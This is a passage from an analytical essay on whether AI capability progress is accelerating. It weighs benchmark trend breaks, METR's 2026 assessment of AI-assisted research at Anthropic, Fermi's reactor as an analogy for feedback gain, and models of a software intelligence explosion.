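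The fourth measure, based on programming puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which might be too little to show a change in trend. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests that ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement artefact, in which case their agreement would be weaker evidence of acceleration.

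A trend break at the frontier can also arise when one company overtakes another. Suppose company A starts at 100 points and gains 10 a year, while company B starts at 90 and gains 20. They draw level after a year, and the best score then rises twice as fast although neither company has sped up. The blogger nostalgebraist separated the companies' results in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that OpenAI's own rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and the frontier sped up as a result. Anthropic's models showed no break that year but had a similar one in late 2025.

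If two successive causes had each doubled the pace of the whole field, it would now be moving four times as fast. nostalgebraist pointed out that each company had sped up only once, and asked whether Anthropic's speed-up was simply the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems that help with AI research.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Public models reach as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and models could do nearly all of an expanded set by early 2026 (*Progress Report*, 2026). *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from that time,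 put the growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand from a small base. METR's November estimate does not show this slowdown yet.

### A new kind of optimisation

Reinforcement learning changed what models are optimised for, so a trend break that follows it is not a case of steady optimisation producing a sudden jump. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for solving a problem, whether or not anyone has written down the solution. Adding this second stage resembles the change of target in Christiano's account of human evolution, or the arrival of cultural learning as a second optimiser in Pope's.

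A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that the underlying model hardly changed. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher, so a small addition to the design seems to have had a large effect. That is fair for the pretrained network, but large-scale reinforcement learning takes substantial training, and reasoning models also use more computation on every question. Epoch AI notes that these changes arrived within months of one another, so we can't tell from the test results how much each contributed.

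The three Sonnet models come closer to a controlled comparison, since loss stayed constant and a single company trained them all. Their AECI scores rose by 2.9 points and then by 7.6. We don't know how much reinforcement learning each model received, so we can't tell whether the larger gain came from more of it. A proper test would apply reinforcement learning to a single pretrained model at a constant rate and measure its ability at closely spaced points. A jump in ability between two neighbouring points would support Yudkowsky much more directly than anything in the companies' release histories.

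### Did Claude Mythos jump?

Claude Mythos, which first appeared as a preview in April 2026, may be an example of a real jump in capability. Users reported a leap in what it could do. The index evidence comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which graphs AECI scores over time.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to see how well the scores fitted a jump, a steeper slope or both. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but dprkay found that the scores fitted well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

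The scores that 机器之心 reports also suggest a steeper slope. AECI rose by about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 30 points a year from Fable 5 (169.9 in June 2026) to Opus 5.5 (177.4 in September). Unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November. Part of the steepening may have come before Mythos, since nostalgebraist dates the break in Anthropic's trend to late 2025.

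There was almost no jump in training loss. It fell from 0.279 to 0.250 in 14 months. At the rate from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would have taken about 20 months, so Mythos Preview was about half a year ahead of trend. AI Impacts counted a jump as moderate only if it was at least ten years ahead of trend, though that is a demanding standard in a field where the best models are seldom more than a few months old.

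Any jump may also have come from a larger increase in the inputs. dprkay treated Mythos as a new, larger family that replaced Opus at the top of Anthropic's range. If a company skips the sizes in between, a steep but continuous curve looks like a jump, as in the earlier example with models a hundred times apart in computing power. Comparing Opus with Mythos would then show what a bigger model can do, but give little evidence about whether capability would have jumped if size had grown steadily.

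The evidence is also thin. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. dprkay's result depends on leaving out the Sonnet models, and a line with both a jump and a change of slope can fit a handful of points more easily than a line with only one of them. On present evidence, a steeper slope is more likely than not, but it is unclear whether there was also a jump.

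Others doubt that benchmark gains, sudden or gradual, carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that forecasters infer from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google observed on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A large gap doesn't rule out a jump, since real tasks may be harder by a constant factor. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, so progress had been faster on benchmarks than on real work.

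### When a model becomes worth using

The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that a modest gain in reliability changed what people could use models for. This could explain why users report a sudden jump even though the index shows only a change in slope.

Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a job. If its time horizon is h hours, it completes a job of t hours with probability 0.5^(t/h). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, its success on a job that takes a person eight hours would develop like this:

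| Months | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Success on an eight-hour job | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | 50% | 71% | 84% |

Now suppose that checking the model's work takes six hours, and that if the model has failed, the user must do the whole eight-hour job by hand. Trying the model first takes 6 + 8(1 − p) hours on average, where p is its success rate. At 71% that is 8.3 hours, so the user is better off working alone. At 84% it is 7.3 hours, so the user is better off trying the model first on every job of this kind. The user therefore goes from never using the model to always using it, even though it saves less than an hour per job on average.

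Berge's theorem applies here too. When p reaches 75%, the best choice switches at once, but the best achievable result changes continuously and only its slope changes abruptly. The number of times people use a model will therefore jump at that point, while the hours saved will show a break in trend.

Users differ in how long checking takes. For someone who needs two hours instead of six, the model becomes worth using at a success rate of 25%, which it reaches about eight months earlier in this example. If companies released slightly better models continuously, people would switch at different times and total use would rise gradually. But companies release models months apart, so everyone whose threshold lies between the old model's reliability and the new one's can switch on release day and will report a leap at the same time.

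## When the system adds to its own optimisation

Natural selection doesn't speed up because a brain has improved, and gradient descent follows the same rule however capable the network becomes. AI development may be different, because companies use their models to help build the next ones. A company could keep hiring people and buying computing power at its usual pace while total optimisation pressure on its models rose. Yudkowsky called this a cycle and treated it as a very regular kind of cascade, in which much the same step repeats.

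### Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky's example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape, and others split more atoms. The reactor's gain, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. In AI development, the gain would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement causes.

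If k is below one, a single split causes k more, which cause k² more, and so on. As with the chain of teachers and pupils, the total is 1/(1 − k):

| Gain (k) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from a single push | 2 | 10 | 100 | about 1,670 |

If the gain is exactly one, each round of improvement is as large as the last, and the total grows as long as the process runs. If the gain is above one, each round is larger than the last.

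On 2 December 1942, Fermi had a neutron-absorbing control rod withdrawn from the pile in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, as the formula predicts when a steady trickle of neutrons starts new chains. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep rising. The gain had reached 1.0006. The radiation doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for the radiation to increase about 16,000-fold.

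A gain of 0.9994 would have been only 0.12% lower. Starting with 1,000 neutrons and no outside supply, the two cases develop like this:

| Rounds | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons at k = 0.9994 | 1,000 | 942 | 549 | about 2 |
| Neutrons at k = 1.0006 | 1,000 | 1,062 | 1,822 | about 403,000 |

At two minutes per doubling, a round took about a tenth of a second on average, so 10,000 rounds took around 17 minutes. Someone counting neutrons would have seen little difference in the first ten seconds. As the gain passes one, the growth rate changes from slightly negative to slightly positive without a jump, but the outcome depends on whether the gain is above or below one.

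Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach a gain of one between its 56th and 57th layers, so the threshold did not surprise him. He could also check his progress by tracking the reciprocal of the total, which equals 1 − k and falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0006 in the first table. If every layer adds about the same amount to k, the reciprocal falls in a straight line, so he could predict well in advance where it would reach zero. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who lacked Fermi's theory and assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have endangered the university.

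Commenters disagreed about what the reactor example proved. One thought Hanson resembled Fermi more than Yudkowsky did, because Hanson had a worked-out model and Yudkowsky was warning that models can fail. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism and tested its predictions, whereas Hanson was fitting a rough trend to a few historical events. That commenter added that Yudkowsky had no quantitative model either, so the example made his view plausible but didn't show that it was right.

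Yudkowsky himself called the reactor analogy inexact. A reactor repeats the same reaction, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Discoveries also differ so much that nobody has a common unit for counting them. He suggested looking broadly enough to ignore these differences and asking what an AI's average gain is. He expected a discontinuity when AIs became able to do AI theory themselves.

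### Between fizzling out and exploding

If an outside process improves something at a constant rate m, then

dy/dt = m

and y rises in a straight line. If the improvement itself does the improving, the rate depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = my

and y grows exponentially. Yudkowsky compared the two to a bond whose owner spends the interest and one whose owner reinvests it. With y starting at 1 and m at 0.1 a year, y reaches 6 after 50 years in the first case and 148 in the second.

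Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 that a self-improving AI would probably either stall quickly, because each improvement failed to lead to others, or improve explosively. Steady progress between these extremes would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He thought it would be strange if computers kept improving at their familiar exponential rate once they were doing the research themselves.

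A reader objected that Yudkowsky's own equation has no such gap. In dy/dt = my, m can take any value, and the doubling time, 0.69/m, shortens gradually as m rises, so no special value separates slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by saying he was predicting only that AI would miss the narrow range of speeds that people find manageable, because most possible speeds are far slower or far faster. Another reader replied that people will do all the early work of improving an AI and so will set its pace at the start.

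The reactor has a threshold because neutrons escape, so a weak chain dies out. Software improvements don't escape, but they do get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* sets that difficulty against the feedback from AI systems doing research. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from better software alone, without more computing power. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, and others express the condition for one as a number, r:

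r = doublings of software quality per doubling of cumulative research effort

Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and doubling software quality lets those computers do twice as much research. If r is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AIs also work twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the AIs' speed grows by more than the amount of research needed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

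| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time needed, relative to the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 1 year |
| 1.25 | 1.7 times | 0.87 times | 3.4 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 16 days |

Yudkowsky was right that perfectly steady exponential growth requires an exact value of r. But when r is between 0.8 and 1.25, the pace changes by less than a fifth with each doubling, so growth can follow a middle course for several years. At r = 1.25, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. Software can't improve without limit on fixed hardware, so the formula must fail before then.

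The main objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments, and software can't supply more of it. If labour and computing power matter equally, research output depends on the square root of their product. Doubling the labour then raises output only 1.41-fold, and r has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. In a stricter version of the objection, the scarcer input limits output, so extra labour adds nothing when computing power is scarcer. Forethought based its estimates on past software progress and the growing effort needed to sustain it. People did most of that research, so the estimates are an uncertain guide to what AIs could do.

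### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence of feedback at an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access did not include unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

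METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The published case rests mostly on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
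| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The benchmarks were also running out of questions that the best models couldn't answer.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

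Because of the redactions, readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and told METR it wanted to avoid helping competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

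These omissions matter most for the 80% figure. AECI is an index of test scores, so it can show that progress sped up but not why.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

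A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the software uses it. The growth of computing power hasn't accelerated, so any acceleration in total progress has to come from software. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast for the rate of total progress to double. If it supplied half, it must improve three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for doubt about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

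Cotra then assumed that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so output rises only with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold increase in output therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more labour each month. Her rough estimate for the present was a tenfold increase in labour, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally estimated the benefit of their internal models at about twelvefold.

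The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation assumes that computing power is not the main bottleneck. If computing power mattered more than labour, the same doubling would require much more than tenfold help. The staff's estimate would then be too small to explain the doubling, and something else would have to account for the rest.

Counts of code support the direction of Cotra's estimate but are hard to convert into research output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if a line of code was worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

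Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's twofold acceleration with the 80% share and found that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This gives a crude estimate of the gain, k. If outside effort alone would have produced one unit of progress and feedback raises that to 1.7, then 1/(1 − k) = 1.7, so k is about 0.41. At that gain, feedback amplifies people's work but would die away if they stopped.

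That estimate treats all improvements as equal and assumes that most of their effects have already appeared. The gain also needn't stay fixed. At 0.7 the speed-up would be 3.3-fold, and at 0.9 it would be tenfold. Each equal increase towards 1 has a larger effect than the last, so a company whose gain rose steadily would see its progress accelerate sharply even before the loop could sustain itself.

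Unlike Fermi, forecasters had no reliable calculation in advance. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The result surprised Lifland and colleagues so much that they all changed their forecasts. They now think AIs will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

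### What caused the late-2025 trend break

The rival explanation, which nostalgebraist raised, is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's similar break in 2024, because the agents then were not good enough. If reinforcement learning explains that break, it could also explain Anthropic's, and Anthropic could be faster today because it was already slightly faster before.

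This account answers Cotra's argument that sustaining a faster pace takes ever more labour. OpenAI's new pace lasted without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year at a roughly steady rate, compared with 6 for other models. Developers could keep increasing reinforcement learning quickly for a while because it started from a small base. The same growth could have sustained Anthropic's pace into 2026.

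The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Kaplan credited to reinforcement learning, counts against nostalgebraist's view because it falls within METR's baseline period. For nostalgebraist to be right, the scale of reinforcement learning must have changed greatly afterwards. METR's confidence about training computation doesn't rule this out, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR should have been able to see such a shift, since Mowshowitz quotes it as having had figures for computation in each area, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

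The two explanations may both be partly right, and METR's account already combines them to some extent. A new training method could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it going a year later. This order is plausible because a model can't speed up research until researchers have it and have learned to use it. dprkay likewise expected a long delay before a model affected later ones, and suspected that Anthropic's own use of Mythos had added a moderate acceleration.

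OpenAI is a useful comparison because it also uses its own models heavily. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) used OpenAI's published figures to argue that METR's conclusion was too strong. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI tokens by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen roughly eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. If AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 expected to see a similar effect at OpenAI unless the companies were following entirely different strategies.

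If computing power were the bottleneck, the number of experiments would probably stay flat. A flat count could also miss real progress, because AI might help researchers choose better experiments or run larger ones. The count casts doubt on code as a measure of research, but it can't show whether the research itself sped up.

More data could help distinguish between the explanations. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused a single change, the slope of Anthropic's AECI scores should stay near its new value, then fall as that method stops expanding quickly. If feedback is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the models improve, even while headcount and computing power grow at their old rates. One year of scores after the break is not enough to tell a straight line from a gentle upward curve.

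### Whether the loop can accelerate

Progress can be faster because of AI without continuing to accelerate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore treated the arrival of full automation and the acceleration that might follow it as separate questions. He took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. He divided the loop into three links:

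| Link | What Davidson concluded |
|---|---|
| More capable models supply more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger than he had thought, but computing power may still limit it |
| More research effort produces more capable models | Slightly stronger than he had thought |

Doubts about what caused the speed-up change which link the evidence supports. If reinforcement learning produced most of it, AI labour contributed less than METR believes, but ordinary research effort must have yielded more progress than expected. Davidson argued that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate of at least one link.

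His reply to the strict bottleneck objection was that progress had roughly doubled while only labour grew faster. That could not have happened if computing power alone determined the rate of progress. The reply is sound if AI labour caused the speed-up, but it is much weaker on nostalgebraist's account, in which a better training method caused it.

Even a real speed-up from labour leaves room for a bottleneck later. Suppose computing power is fixed, and compare Cotra's square-root rule with a rule under which research can never go more than four times as fast:

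| Research labour, relative to the start | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research output under the square-root rule | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Research output with a ceiling of four | 1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The second rule is output = 1/(0.75/L + 0.25), where L is labour. The two rules give almost the same research output with ten times the labour, but with a hundred times, one gives more than twice as much as the other. Davidson considered this sort of delayed bottleneck the most plausible kind all along. He also noted that some of the best algorithms may only work, or only show their value, in larger training runs, which would slow software research if computing power stopped growing.

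METR reported no foreseeable bottleneck, and Davidson counted that as evidence against these limits. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not resolve such disagreements, because people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

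Davidson thought the evidence favoured accelerating progress but did not settle the question. He expected full automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he thought society could not handle that pace. Such a speed-up would be a break in the trend on a capability curve.
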